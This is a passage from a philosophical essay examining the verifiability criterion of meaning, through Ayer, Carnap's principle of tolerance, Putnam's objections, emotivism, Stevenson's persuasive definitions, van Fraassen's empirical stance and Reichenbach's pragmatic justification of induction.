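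Ayer saw one advantage and one drawback in doing so. The advantage is that people stop looking on the metaphysician as "a sort of scientific overlord", someone who does the same work as a scientist but uncovers a deeper layer of facts. The drawback is that they may overlook what is interesting in metaphysical questions. Bishop Berkeley's absurd-sounding claim that physical objects are ideas in the mind of God came from asking what we can mean when we say that an object exists while nobody perceives it. Ayer thought that one could resist Berkeley's arguments but that they raised important problems.

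The advantage doesn't require the convention, though. We can deny metaphysicians the role of scientific overlord by pointing out that they make no observations and test no predictions, without adding that their sentences lack a truth value. By 1959 Ayer was defending a classification of subjects, and the word "meaningless" added emphasis to it.

Ayer went further in *Logical Positivism and its Legacy* (Magee, 1978), a television interview with the British broadcaster and philosopher Bryan Magee. When Magee asked what he now thought the movement's main defects had been, Ayer replied that the worst was probably that "nearly all of it was false". He was speaking of logical positivism as a whole, but most of the doctrines he then discussed are also in *Language, Truth and Logic*. He said that nobody can reduce statements about ashtrays to statements about sense-data, and that his accounts of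 the past and of other minds had been wrong. He also doubted whether mathematics is true by convention.

Ayer's complaint about the criterion was different. He said he had tried several times to formulate it and had always let in either too little or too much. That is a fault in a definition, but it doesn't make the definition false, and more careful wording might fix it. So the remark doesn't commit him to saying that the criterion was false.

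Ayer still thought that positivism had been "true in spirit". He borrowed an image from the American pragmatist William James, who asked for the cash value of statements. Ayer said the early positivists had believed in a gold standard, on which anyone could exchange a statement for a fixed quantity of observations. He thought there wasn't enough gold for that, but that the currency still needed some backing, so it remained important to ask how one would test what somebody says. Magee remembered Oxford undergraduates after the war pressing people with this question on every subject, and Ayer thought he was partly to blame.

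### Assertions and proposals

Carnap had worked out the same reply more carefully, more than a decade before Ayer gave it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rudolf Carnap* explains that he thought the supposed problems of philosophy came largely from inadequate tools, so he thought about languages much as an engineer thinks about machines. An engineer can describe an existing machine, work out how a possible one would behave, or suggest building one, and only the suggestion is neither true nor false.

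Carnap drew a similar distinction in *On the Character of Philosophic Problems* (1934), the article in which he imagined the positivists cutting off the branch they sat on. Uebel quotes the scheme. A philosophical thesis may be an assertion about the present language of science, about every language of some kind, or about at least one language. It may also be a proposal to build the language of science in a certain way, or to investigate a language with certain properties. Applied to the verifiability criterion, the scheme gives five readings:

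- In the language of science today, some possible observation bears on every synthetic sentence.
- In every language, some possible observation bears on every synthetic sentence.
- There is a language in which some possible observation bears on every synthetic sentence.
- I propose that we build the language of science so that some possible observation bears on every synthetic sentence.
- I wish to investigate a language in which some possible observation bears on every synthetic sentence.

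The claim about today's science is empirical, and someone could check it by reading what scientists write. The claim about every language looks false, since English seems to contain Bradley's sentences. The claim that there is such a language is true but modest, since one could construct a tiny language in which speakers could say only that a certain place is red or warm. All of these claims are meaningful by the criterion, because observation can test those about languages people speak, and those about constructed languages follow from the languages' rules.

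On the last two readings, the criterion asserts nothing. Carnap held that a proposal should be judged by whether what it recommends is simpler or better suited to some scientific purpose. Something neither true nor false might seem to be cognitively meaningless, and Putnam took the positivists to have said this about their own principle. Uebel replies that calling a proposal meaningless misdescribes it, because a proposal is not an attempt to state a truth. Builders who hear "let's put the door on the south side" know what they would have to do to carry it out. Similarly, a proposal for a language specifies features that the finished language will have.

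In 1934 Carnap didn't say which reading of the criterion he preferred. He first explicitly chose to treat it as a proposal in his next major work on the subject, though Uebel sees no reason to think he had held a different view before.

### The principle of tolerance

Carnap combined this distinction with his principle of tolerance. "In logic there are no morals", he wrote in *The Logical Syntax of Language* (1934). The principle allows people to build any form of language they wish, but anyone who wants to discuss their language must state its rules clearly instead of offering philosophical arguments for it.

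Tolerance changes what some disputes are about. Suppose one philosopher says that numbers are classes, and another says that they are a basic kind of thing that can't be analyzed further. If they mean that numbers must be so in every language, at least one of them is wrong. But if each means only that we can construct a satisfactory arithmetic that way, they may both be right, and they can compare which system is easier to use.

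Carnap (1937), in *Testability and Meaning*, applied his principle of tolerance to the criterion itself. He complained that people usually ask whether a sentence is meaningful without mentioning a language, which leaves the question incomplete and unanswerable. If the language already exists, we can ask whether a string of words is one of its sentences, and then whether observation could confirm it. These are theoretical questions with true or false answers. But if we have yet to construct the language, we can only ask how to proceed, and we answer by making a decision. He recommended dropping the word "meaningless" from such discussions because it had too many vague associations, and saying instead, for example, that a sentence is not confirmable in a given language.

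He therefore revised the Circle's verdict on the sentence about a stone thinking about Vienna. Their mistake was to express a decision about the form of the language as if it were an assertion, which he noted is a habit of philosophers. He did not say they were wrong to leave the sentence out of the language of science. He saw nothing odd about such omissions, since a language for economics would contain counterparts of only a small part of the sentences of English, and nobody would infer that the rest are nonsense. Even in a language adequate for the whole of science, he did not want counterparts of most sentences in the books of metaphysicians.

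### Which requirement to propose

Carnap thought that the old requirement of verifiability should be modified rather than rejected, because it had excluded some scientific sentences along with the metaphysical ones. He now formulated empiricism as a requirement on the language of science and described four versions of it. The versions differ in whether we must know a method of testing a sentence, or whether it is enough that some possible observation would confirm it. They also differ in whether we must be able to confirm a sentence as fully as a report on one observable thing, or only partially. Requiring full confirmation excludes unrestricted laws such as "all copper expands when heated".

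| | We must know a method of testing | Possible confirmation is enough |
|---|---|---|
| **Excludes unrestricted laws** | Complete testability | Complete confirmability |
| **Admits unrestricted laws** | Testability | Confirmability |

Carnap recommended the most liberal version, the requirement of confirmability, on which "every synthetic sentence must be confirmable". He thought it strong enough to exclude transcendent metaphysics, which nobody can confirm even partially. A scientist could adopt a stricter version for himself, "though not for all scientists". Carnap had no theoretical objection to the stricter versions but found them inconvenient for scientific work.

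Carnap illustrated what he meant by inconvenience with a sentence about the stars. C. I. Lewis and Schlick had both considered the claim that the stars would continue in their courses if every mind vanished from the universe. Both said it was unverifiable, since nobody would be there to look. Carnap restated it as the prediction that if there are no living things in a million years, the planets will then be where they should be according to the laws of mechanics, given their present positions. Astronomers have tested these laws very often, and the laws don't depend on whether anything is alive. So we already have good evidence for the prediction, although no one could confirm it completely.

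An astronomer who wants to calculate the motions of the planets therefore has a reason to reject complete confirmability as a rule for her language, because it would exclude the general laws she uses. She has no similar reason to admit sentences about the Absolute, which wouldn't help her calculate anything. These are good reasons given her purpose, but they don't show that the strict rule is false or that sentences about the Absolute are false.

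### Questions about a whole framework

Carnap (1950), in *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology*, extended this treatment to questions about what exists. To talk about a new kind of thing, people need new ways of speaking and rules for using them, which together he called a linguistic framework. Once they adopt one, they can ask questions within it, which Carnap called internal questions. People who use the ordinary language of things can ask whether there is a white piece of paper on the desk, or whether King Arthur ever lived, and look for evidence. People who use the language of numbers can ask whether there is a prime number above a hundred, and work out the answer from the rules.

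Philosophers also ask whether the world of things is real, or whether there really are numbers. "Are there numbers?" has a trivial answer as an internal question, since five is a number. Philosophers who argue about it at length will say they are instead asking about the status of the whole system before anyone adopts it. Carnap called this an external question, and thought it makes sense only as the practical question of whether to use the framework. On his view, the realist and the idealist in Ayer's gallery would be recommending different ways of talking about the picture.

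Facts are relevant to a practical question of this kind but do not settle it. For example, physicists give positions in space by three coordinates. Carnap remarked that it might be advisable to use four if people confirmed beyond reasonable doubt what some claimed to have seen at seances, such as a ball passing out of a sealed box. The usefulness of a framework is a factual matter and a matter of degree. But Carnap held that the success of the language of things only makes it advisable to keep using it, and does not confirm that the world of things is real.

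He refused to count external questions as theoretical because, he said, philosophers who ask about the reality of numbers had not formulated their question in the common language of science. Until they gave it a clear cognitive interpretation, others were justified in suspecting that it was a pseudo-question. This sounds much like the verifiability criterion, and Putnam emphasized the resemblance.

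### Can anyone argue for the proposal?

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), which Uebel discusses at length, Putnam made two objections to the claim that the criterion is only a proposal. One was that the positivists also argued for it. According to Putnam, they held that the methods of logic, mathematics and empirical science exhaust rational justification. He thought no argument for the criterion could rely on those methods alone, so by the positivists' own standard their arguments "were (and had to be) non-starters". He thought the same reasoning defeats any view that identifies rationality with following a fixed list of public norms, since no one can show by those norms that they are the whole of rationality.

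Uebel asks why arguing for a proposal should be a non-starter. A person who argues for a proposal is trying to show that it will help to achieve some aim, not that it is true, and ordinary evidence bears on whether it will help. This answers Putnam on the point at issue, because people can find out by observation whether a language with the confirmability requirement helps astronomers make predictions or helps scientists in different countries check each other's work.

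But this kind of evidence presupposes the aim. If someone asks why he should care about prediction, or why he should care about it more than contemplating the Absolute, it is much less clear what observation could answer him. Putnam thought that reasoning about what is good is part of rationality and can't be separated from reasoning about what is true. Uebel complains, perhaps rightly, that Putnam never said what the standards for such reasoning are. Carnap doesn't need an answer to this as long as he speaks only to people who already share his aims, but he would need one to show that everyone ought to share them.

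### Does tolerance depend on the criterion?

Putnam also objected that Carnap's position is circular. Carnap compared choosing a language to choosing an engine for an aeroplane, and thought people should tolerate different choices. Putnam argued that this tolerance makes sense only if no choice corresponds to the way things really are. And Carnap could say that only because he dismissed questions about the way things really are as lacking cognitive sense, which "is just the Verification Principle". If so, Carnap can't appeal to tolerance to treat the criterion as an optional proposal.

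Thomas Ricketts replied in 1994 that Putnam had put the burden of argument in the wrong place. Putnam's objection assumes that the notion of "the way things really are", apart from any language, is clear enough that Carnap must argue against it. Carnap would instead ask what it means. On Ricketts's reading, Carnap's empiricism consists in endorsing certain standards of evidence and advising people to confine their enquiries to languages that respect them. One can give that advice without first proving a general thesis about language and reality.

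Uebel adds that Carnap need not force anyone to be tolerant. Carnap only needs tolerance to be an option with practical advantages, so that he can construct languages and leave metaphysicians to their own work. Putnam, by contrast, pictures him as a militant who must prove metaphysics impossible, and who then argues in a circle. Uebel also points out that people could accept the verifiability proposal without being tolerant. For example, they might think it captures the true nature of scientific reasoning.

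Putnam objected that a Carnap who holds no doctrines and only asks for clarification "is just not the Carnap I knew and loved". Uebel thinks this objection is more about Putnam's image of Carnap than the merits of the position.

I think Putnam had a stronger point than that. If Carnap asks what "the way things really are" means, it matters what answer he would accept. In 1950 he asked for a formulation in the language of science, and suspected a pseudo-question when he didn't get one. A metaphysician could fairly say that this is the old criterion again. Carnap can avoid the circle by saying only that the question has no place in the language he has chosen, and that he sees no reason to add it. But he can't then say that the question has no cognitive content for anyone. Ricketts and Uebel have shown that this weaker position is consistent, and Carnap should perhaps have held it throughout.

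### Declining the proposal

Carnap acknowledged that this position does little to refute metaphysicians. He said in 1937 that he was taking empiricism for granted and did not aim to defend it against "anti-empiricist metaphysics". He expected the discussion between empiricists and their opponents to become clearer if empiricists presented their principle as a requirement, but he didn't say that empiricists would win it.

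Suppose an empiricist recommends the requirement of confirmability to Bradley, and Bradley rejects it. He hasn't contradicted himself or overlooked any evidence. He may agree that the requirement suits astronomers but want a language for describing reality as a whole. In 1936, Ayer would have told him that he was talking nonsense. Carnap can tell him only that his sentences don't belong in the language of science, which doesn't contradict anything Bradley said.

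Under the principle of tolerance, Bradley must still state the rules of his language if he wants others to discuss it, and admirers of the Absolute have seldom done this. The complaint is reasonable, but it applies only to obscure metaphysicians. A philosopher who set out precise axioms about the Absolute and deduced their consequences would meet the requirement, even if no observation were relevant to any of them. The empiricist could still object that the system predicts nothing, and its inventor could reply that he hadn't built it for prediction.

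Uebel cites Richard Creath's view that tolerance puts opponents of metaphysics in a very strong rhetorical position. This is true in one respect, because the opponents no longer have to defend a general theory of meaning, and the metaphysician has to explain what his sentences are good for. But his answer may satisfy him and not them. An empiricist who thinks Bradley ought to want something else can try to change Bradley's mind, but the empiricist is then no longer reporting a discovery about which sentences have meaning.

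## The criterion as an expression of personal disapproval

An empiricist who has no reasons left for proposing the verifiability criterion may still want to say that people should avoid metaphysics. Bradley can deny that claim without contradicting himself, and it is hard to think of an observation that would show it to be true, so by the empiricist's own standard it is neither true nor false. Ayer had a theory about such claims, but he developed it for ethics and did not offer it as an account of his criterion.

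### Ayer on "stealing is wrong"

As an emotivist, Ayer held that moral judgements express feelings and do not state facts. On his account, someone who says "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states only that you stole the money. Ayer compared the word "wrongly" to a tone of horror or special exclamation marks, which show how the speaker feels but add nothing to the facts stated. In his view, the general sentence "Stealing money is wrong" states no fact, and we might as well write "Stealing money!!" He thought people also use moral words to arouse feelings in others and get them to act. He took "It is your duty to tell the truth" to express a command, and "It is good to tell the truth" to express little more than a suggestion.

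Expressing a feeling is different from reporting it. "I am bored" is a report, and it is false if the speaker is enjoying himself. People can also express boredom through tone or gestures while talking about something else. Ayer rejected the theory that "stealing is wrong" reports the speaker's disapproval, because a person can say without contradiction that he sometimes approves of what is wrong. He also rejected the definition of right action as whatever produces the most happiness, because a person can say without contradiction that such an action is sometimes wrong.

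That seemed to leave only the view that people know moral truths by intuition. But intuitions conflict, and Ayer saw no test for choosing between them. On this view, moral judgements would be synthetic statements that nobody could verify, and he admitted that accepting this would undermine his main argument. Emotivism avoided the problem, but he had relied on the criterion to reach it. So someone who explains the criterion as an expression of feeling can't also use it as a premise in an argument for emotivism. They need other grounds, such as the close connection between making a moral judgement and being moved to act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ayer never abandoned emotivism.

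### Separating the fact from the feeling

We can treat the criterion as Ayer treated the remark about the stolen money. When a critic says that Bradley's sentence about the Absolute is metaphysical and people should avoid it, he does two things:

- He states that the sentence is not analytic and that no possible observation bears on it.
- He expresses dislike of such sentences and encourages other people to dislike them.

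Although the dislike is neither true nor false, we can check the statement, at least roughly, by asking Bradley's admirers whether anything they might observe would change their minds and by looking at what they count as evidence when they argue with one another. This won't settle the matter for certain, but weak verification doesn't require certainty.

This reading escapes the self-refutation objection, which depends on the premise that nobody can correctly assert a sentence that is neither true nor false. The critic asserts only the statement about Bradley's sentence, and observation is relevant to that statement. He doesn't assert his dislike, just as someone who says "yuck" at the taste of coriander doesn't assert that coriander is bad.

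A verificationist who offers the criterion as an expression of disapproval still has to be careful about what he dislikes. If he dislikes every sentence that is neither analytic nor empirical, he must also dislike moral judgements, requests to shut the door, and his own remark that "people should avoid metaphysics". He wouldn't be contradicting himself, but he would be doing what he objects to. He can avoid this by disliking only non-empirical claims that people present as statements of fact. His own remark isn't one of these, as long as he doesn't present it as a discovery. If he tells Bradley's admirers that they are objectively mistaken to enjoy metaphysics, he is making the kind of claim he dislikes.

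Church's proof is also less of a problem for a critic of this kind, because he can dislike metaphysics without defining it exactly, just as people can dislike long meetings without defining "long". But this leaves him with no rule for settling borderline cases.

Ayer called the criterion analytic in 1936, a definition in 1946 and a convention in 1959. He did not hold that it expresses personal disapproval. But if someone had asked him whether people *ought* to adopt his definition, his theory of "ought" would have left him little choice but to say that the answer expresses a feeling. Any emotivist defending Carnap's proposals would be in the same position once he ran out of practical reasons. Carnap thought that metaphysical sentences lack cognitive meaning but express an attitude towards life. The Stanford Encyclopedia traces this idea to Wilhelm Dilthey and Friedrich Nietzsche, and notes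 that Ayer didn't take it up in his early work. If the rejection of metaphysics also expresses an attitude, Bradley and his critic are doing much the same thing, though the critic can complain that Bradley presents his attitude as a theory.

### People who don't share the dislike

An obvious problem is that an admirer of Bradley can reply, "I see that you don't like metaphysics, but I do," without contradicting the critic or making any mistake he can point to. Ayer accepted this consequence in ethics. The philosopher G. E. Moore had objected to a similar theory that it made arguments about value impossible. If one man calls thrift a virtue and another calls it a vice, and each is only telling us what he approves of, both may be right. Ayer admitted that on his own theory, too, the two men do not contradict each other, but he replied that people never really argue about pure questions of value.

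Ayer said that when we try to change someone's mind about an action, we argue that he has mistaken the agent's motive or overlooked some of the action's effects. We hope he will feel as we do once he agrees about the facts, and he often does, because he has usually had a similar upbringing. If he accepts all the facts and still disagrees, we can only say that his moral sense is undeveloped, and we "finally resort to mere abuse". Ayer challenged his readers to invent an argument about value that didn't reduce to one about logic or fact, and was confident they would fail.

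Ayer's reply gives the critic of metaphysics some influence, but only over people who already want something that metaphysics fails to provide. The critic can show that philosophers have argued about substance for centuries without agreeing on what would settle the question, or find the faulty step in McTaggart's proof. A student who took up metaphysics hoping to learn about the world as physicists do might well lose interest after hearing these facts, but one who enjoys it as other people enjoy chess could accept them all and carry on.

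The American philosopher C. L. Stevenson gave a fuller account of such disputes. In "Persuasive Definitions" (1938; Polish translation, *Definicje perswazyjne*), he imagined two people arguing about whether a law is just. One may mean that the law relieves poverty, and the other that it treats everyone alike. In that case, the person who says "it isn't just" hasn't denied what the other said. Yet they are right to see each other as opponents, because one supports the law and the other opposes it. Stevenson called this a disagreement in interest, and later a disagreement in attitude. Their beliefs about the law's effects matter because a change of belief may change their attitudes. As the philosopher Leslie Allan explains, such a dispute ends only when the attitudes agree, even if some beliefs still differ.

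Stevenson's account improves on Ayer's, which made it sound as if people had nothing left to disagree about once they agreed on the facts. Suppose two professors agree that no observation bears on the Absolute, but only one wants to keep the course on Bradley, so they can't both get their way. Stevenson explains why they are opposed, but he doesn't promise that any argument will make them agree. He thought philosophers often looked for conclusive proofs in such disputes because they hadn't noticed what kind of disagreement they were having.

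An account of how attitudes change would not satisfy many people, who would still want to know whether metaphysics *really* is worthless. Stevenson had met the same demand in ethics from readers who wanted to be guided by truth rather than influence. *That Simple, Indefinable, Nonnatural Property Good* (1982) quotes his reply that he didn't understand: "What is this truth to be about?" He could find no special property of goodness and did not know what to look for. This is a fair challenge, but a defender of the criterion can't rely on it much, because refusing a question until somebody explains what to look for applies something like the criterion again.

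### "Meaningless" as a persuasive definition

Stevenson also had a name, "persuasive definition", for what the positivists were doing with the word "meaningless". A persuasive definition gives a familiar word a new descriptive meaning but leaves its emotional force mostly unchanged, and people use it, knowingly or not, to change what others approve of. He imagined a community in which "cultured" meant widely read and acquainted with the arts, and gradually became a compliment. Then someone who cared more about imaginative sensitivity announced that *real* culture is imaginative sensitivity. He was using the word's favorable force to shift people's admiration from reading to imagination, not reporting how they used the word.

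Stevenson took an example from literature, the nineteenth-century critics who said that Alexander Pope was "not a poet". The critics defined "poet" narrowly, and anyone who accepted their definition also denied Pope an honourable title, so readers had to decide whether they shared the critics' low opinion of him. Stevenson thought that "metaphysics is meaningless" worked in the same way, because it reserves a word of praise for science and applies the insulting word "nonsense" to metaphysics. He saw little gain in saying that metaphysics lacks only *cognitive* meaning. If "cognitive" means "analytic or empirically verifiable" and is also a compliment, the positivist is saying that metaphysical statements are neither analytic nor verifiable and so deserve no respect. A metaphysician can agree that they are neither and still maintain that they deserve respect.

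*Persuasive Definition* (Aberdein, 1998) describes the device as a suspect form of moral argument. Stevenson was less severe, and wrote that pointing out persuasion is not the same as condemning it. The critics had noticed real differences between Pope and Milton, as the positivists had between metaphysics and science, which people had often confused. But he doubted that these differences gave the positivists more than half of what they needed to reject metaphysics, and thought they relied on the word "nonsense" for the rest.

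He also doubted that scolding would work, because the impulse towards metaphysics is too strong. He recommended comparing how scientists and metaphysicians use images and metaphors, and studying the needs and confusions that make metaphysics seem necessary. Learning about these might have a more lasting effect on people's attitudes, and they could then use "nonsense" to sum up an attitude they had formed for good reasons.

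Stevenson's analysis is especially awkward for a critic who admits that he is expressing disapproval. A persuasive definition works best when nobody notices the change of meaning. Once the critic has explained that "meaningless" means "no observation bears on it, and I dislike it", a listener can accept the first part without sharing the dislike. The critic would do better to drop the word and say the two things separately.

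### Using the norm in an argument

People also reason with norms, and this causes trouble for any view on which norms only express feelings. The British philosopher Peter Geach pressed the difficulty in the 1960s and credited the underlying point to the German logician Gottlob Frege, so it is known as the Frege–Geach problem. Consider this argument:

- People should avoid metaphysics.
- If people should avoid metaphysics, universities should stop teaching it.
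- So universities should stop teaching metaphysics.

The argument looks valid, since anyone who accepts its premises seems bound to accept its conclusion. An admirer of Bradley could accept the conditional premise but think universities should go on teaching metaphysics, and so infer that people shouldn't avoid it. When she says "if people should avoid metaphysics", she expresses no dislike of metaphysics. So in the conditional, those words can't get their meaning from expressing dislike.

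If the words mean one thing on their own and another after "if", the argument is no better than this one: "Tom is at the bank. If Tom is at the bank, he is beside the river. So he is beside the river." If Tom is at the bank to cash a cheque, the conclusion doesn't follow. Validity itself is also a difficulty for the emotivist, because we usually call an argument valid when its premises can't be true while its conclusion is false, and on the emotivist's view "people should avoid metaphysics" can't be true.

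Separating the fact from the feeling solves part of the problem. Ayer argued that if "God exists" is nonsense, then so is "God does not exist". A devout believer can accept this conditional without disliking religion, so "nonsense" can't merely express dislike here. But the factual part of the word's meaning is enough for Ayer's purpose, because any observation that bears on a statement also bears on its denial. The argument about universities is different because it depends on a claim about what people *should* do, and no fact about observation can replace that claim.

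The philosopher Simon Blackburn proposed in the 1980s that conditionals of this kind express attitudes towards combinations of attitudes. On this proposal, someone who accepts the conditional premise disapproves of combining a dislike of metaphysics with being content for universities to teach it. If he accepts both premises but rejects the conclusion, he has a combination of attitudes that he disapproves of. Critics replied that this makes him like a person who breaks his own resolutions, whereas he seems to have made a mistake in logic. Philosophers have since developed more elaborate answers and still disagree about whether any of them works.

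The problem matters less to someone who only wants to decide what to read. He can reason "Avoid metaphysics; this book is metaphysics; so avoid this book". Ayer allowed for such reasoning when he said that people who disapprove of a type of action can argue about whether a particular action is of that type. But someone who is still deciding whether to adopt the norm will want to ask what would follow if he did, which requires conditionals.

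### Van Fraassen's empirical stance

The philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen developed the fullest version of this approach in *The Empirical Stance* (2002). He denies that being an empiricist consists in believing a doctrine. In *Précis*, his summary of the book, he finds "a pattern of recurrent rebellion against metaphysics" at the centre of the empiricist tradition. He does not call metaphysics meaningless, however, and his position contains much more than dislike.

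Van Fraassen argues against the usual assumption that to hold a philosophical position is to believe some statement. For empiricism, the statement might be that experience is the only source of information about the world. Teller (2004), in *What Is a Stance?*, reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

1. According to the statement, experience is the only source of support for claims that could have been false.
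2. The statement itself could have been false.
3. Experience cannot support it.
4. So, if the statement is true, nothing supports it.

Empiricists object to metaphysicians for making factual claims that go beyond experience, but they would be making one themselves if their own thesis were a factual claim. PhilPapers' *empirical stance* describes the same difficulty differently. If empiricism is a factual belief, then by its own standard it might be false, yet empiricists treat it as a fixed presupposition when they reject their rivals. Van Fraassen concluded that empiricism must be something other than a factual belief.

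This resembles Russell's complaint that nobody could know empiricism to be true, and a critic can question the same premise by arguing that experience does support a modest empiricism. Bozzo's *On What Empiricism Cannot Be* argues that van Fraassen begs the question. Teller, who is more sympathetic, thinks van Fraassen's argument shows only that an empiricist can't regard the statement as one that reason supports over its rivals. The empiricist might still believe it, as a gambler can fervently believe that his lucky number is about to come up. That is true, but a belief held in this way wouldn't give a metaphysician a reason to change her mind, as empiricists wanted their doctrine to do.

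For van Fraassen, a stance is a cluster of attitudes, commitments and values. It usually involves some beliefs, but he wrote that it "can persist through changes of belief" (quoted in Metapsychology's *The Empirical Stance*). Materialism is one of his examples. Nobody has found a lasting definition of "material", and materialists have stayed materialists while physicists changed their theories. He thinks we understand materialists better as people committed to following current physics, whatever it turns out to contain.

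Chakravartty (2004), in *Stance relativism*, sums up the opposing stances as policies. Metaphysicians accept demands to explain what we observe by something underlying it, and answer by postulating things. Empiricists reject both the demands and the answers, and take the sciences as their model of inquiry. For example, a metaphysician may ask what makes all red things red, and answer that each "instantiates" a universal, redness. The empiricist replies that we already understood that the things were red, and that instantiation is more obscure than what it was supposed to explain.

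The policy of following the sciences is hard to reconcile with the others, because scientists often postulate things that nobody can observe. Chakravartty suggests that van Fraassen objects only to accepting explanations that appeal to such things as true, and would let scientists use them to build theories that make better predictions.

Alston (1954), in *Are Positivists Metaphysicians?*, had already questioned whether anyone can escape metaphysics by replacing beliefs with decisions. His target was the positivists' proposals about language. He argued that someone who decides to use only physical vocabulary behaves just as he would if he had denied that private feelings exist. Such a decision also seemed to him quite unlike the suggestion that people say "who" instead of "whom", though positivists could call both linguistic proposals. He added that the German philosopher Johann Fichte had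 treated his first principles as voluntary choices, and that everyone calls Fichte a metaphysician.

One could answer that a court may exclude hearsay without judging it false. But Alston is right about some cases. A doctor who refused to consider private feelings might neglect a patient's pain, even if the refusal was only a decision about language. Refusing to ask what all red things share doesn't seem to cause similar harm.

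### Is every stance as good as any other?

Van Fraassen's view of rationality, which he calls voluntarism, makes it difficult for him to criticise metaphysicians. He holds that people may rationally adopt any stance and any beliefs, as long as the beliefs are consistent and their degrees of confidence don't commit them to accepting bets that are certain to lose money overall. Metaphysicians can meet these conditions, and so, it seems, can someone who expects the future to be unlike the past. Chakravartty thinks one could raise the standard by requiring people to learn from past experience, but empiricists and metaphysicians would both still pass.

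He concludes that van Fraassen has no case against metaphysics. Complaints that universals are obscure, or that redness needs no explaining, will convince only people who already share the empiricist's sense of what is obscure and what needs explaining. To everyone else, the empiricist is "asserting a distaste". A metaphysician who says that empiricists are missing something important is in the same position, so neither side can refute the other.

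Van Fraassen anticipated the charge of relativism. He admitted that adopting a stance is like converting to a cause or a religion, but denied that values are "dismissably relative", since people argue rationally about ethics and politics. Chakravartty replies that they do this by showing an opponent that his view leads to something even he can't accept. A socialist, for instance, may argue that capitalism produces inequalities that capitalists themselves would deplore. Chakravartty thinks an empiricist can't argue this way against a metaphysician while conceding that the metaphysician's stance is consistent and coherent.

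This seems too quick. Capitalism is presumably consistent too, at least in the thin sense van Fraassen requires. The socialist's argument works because it appeals to something else the capitalist cares about. Metaphysicians generally care about understanding things. If an empiricist can get one of them to admit that she understands red things no better after postulating redness, he has shown that her method fails by her own standard. She may well deny it, but they would then be arguing about whether the explanation helps her understand anything, and that is more than a clash of tastes.

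Teller defends van Fraassen by comparing stances with policies. A policy is neither true nor false, but people can argue for or against it by appealing to facts and to values they already hold. For example, guide dog trainers who use only Labradors can defend this policy by pointing out that Labradors do the job well and are easy to find, and that testing other breeds would not be worthwhile. Someone can also defend a rule against discrimination in hiring by appealing to a broader commitment to treating people fairly. Teller adds that people can set a policy aside in a particular case. He avoids wearing brown because he finds it hard to match, but he might wear a brown jacket if it were the only warm one available.

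These arguments always depend on some value that the other person accepts. The trainers can't persuade someone who has no interest in guide dogs, and an empiricist who wants to persuade Bradley's admirers has to find something they want that his policy would help them get. Teller doesn't claim to have disposed of relativism, though he thinks the problem is far from hopeless.

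## Trusting empirical theory as a practical policy

Almost everyone wants at least some of their predictions to come true, whatever they think of metaphysics. People who take medicines, cross bridges or plant crops have to decide what to expect. An empiricist can therefore drop the claim about meaning and offer them a policy about what to rely on:

- Rely on a theory in proportion to the tests it has passed.
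- Rely on what follows from a theory as much as on the theory itself.
- Don't rely on a claim that has no link to any test.

Relying on a claim means using it to decide what to do or what else to believe. A claim is linked to a test if people can make an observation that bears on it, or if a theory they have tested implies it or rules it out.

Ayer tried to live by something like the third rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that as a schoolboy he read Russell's *Sceptical Essays* and kept as his motto its advice that people shouldn't believe things they have no reason to think true. In *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)*, the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly advises readers to ask what to anticipate instead of what to believe, and to discard beliefs that stop giving them anything to anticipate.

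### Unsupported instead of meaningless

Under the third rule, Bradley's remark about the Absolute is unsupported, which is a milder criticism than calling it meaningless. A reader can understand the remark, find it interesting and suspend judgement on it. Ayer had ruled out agnosticism, but under this rule an agnostic can again say that either God exists or he doesn't, and that nobody has evidence either way.

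Ayer avoided the milder charge because a metaphysician could reply that his claim may still be true. An empiricist who adopts the policy has to grant this, and can add only that a claim with nothing in its favour is a poor basis for a decision.

In return, the policy escapes the self-refutation objection, as Carnap's proposals did. The claim that people do better by following it is empirical. Researchers could test it, for example, by comparing patients whose doctors prescribe drugs that have passed trials with patients whose doctors go by intuition.

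Unsupported claims also differ from false ones. In "No Logical Positivist I" (2008), which *This Territory Does Not Exist* quotes at length, Yudkowsky imagines a chocolate cake that forms in the centre of the sun and then dissolves. Nobody could detect it. But we know what cakes and the sun are, and well-tested theories imply that the centre of the sun contained hydrogen and helium at the time. Yudkowsky concludes that the story is meaningful and almost certainly false. Someone who follows the policy should reject the story about the cake but suspend judgement on Bradley's remark, which no tested theory implies or rules out.

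### The argument from past success

Well-tested theories have usually gone on working. Trusting them for that reason relies on an inductive argument, which assumes that the cases people haven't observed are like the ones they have. Hume asked what could support that assumption. Logic can't, because nature could change tomorrow without contradiction. Past experience can't either, unless we already assume that the past is a guide to the future, so the track record of science will persuade only someone who already accepts induction.

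Ayer agreed with Hume. In 1956 he thought philosophers could do no better than admit the gap and describe how people actually justify such inferences. In 1973 he wrote that we hold on to our theories "because we find that they work", even though they don't meet the sceptic's standards of proof. That fairly describes what sensible people do, but it doesn't give the sceptic a reason to do the same.

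The phrase "in proportion to the tests it has passed" raises a further problem, which Ayer discussed in 1957 using a horse race. Suppose a bettor knows that a horse won its last race, that the ground is wet and that the jockey is new. On the logical conception of probability, which Carnap defended, each piece of evidence gives the horse a probability of winning, and so does all the evidence together. Each of these statements of probability is a logical truth. It is common sense to use the probability based on all the evidence, but Ayer could find nothing in logic that made it better than the others. Saying that people who use all their evidence are more often right doesn't help, because that is only another statement of probability. The same problem arises in explaining why we should count a theory's failed tests as well as its successes.

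### Reichenbach's wager

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach accepted Hume's argument but thought Hume had asked for too much by assuming that to justify induction we must show that its conclusions are true. In *The Pragmatic Justification of Induction*, he compares our situation to that of a gravely ill man whose doctor says, "if there is any remedy, it is an operation". The man has good reason to have the operation, though nobody knows whether it will save him.

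The doctor learned about operations by induction. Feigl notes in *On the Vindication of Induction* that all ordinary justifications of actions depend on induction in this way. Reichenbach saw that he needed an argument that did not depend on it.

He began by defining the aim of induction as finding the limit of a frequency. Briesen, in *In Defence of Science*, illustrates this with a poisonous mushroom. Suppose that 800 of the first 1,000 people who eat it die, so that the frequency of death is 0.8. As more people eat it, the frequency may change. It has a limit, *p*, if for any margin we choose, however small, there is a point after which the frequency always stays within that margin of *p*. Reichenbach's rule of induction, now usually called the straight rule, is to take the frequency observed so far as the estimate of the limit, and to revise the estimate as new cases come in. His argument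 then runs:

1. Either the frequency has a limit or it doesn't.
2. If it has a limit, the straight rule will eventually give estimates as close to it as we like.
3. If it has no limit, no method will find one.
4. So if any method can succeed, the straight rule will.

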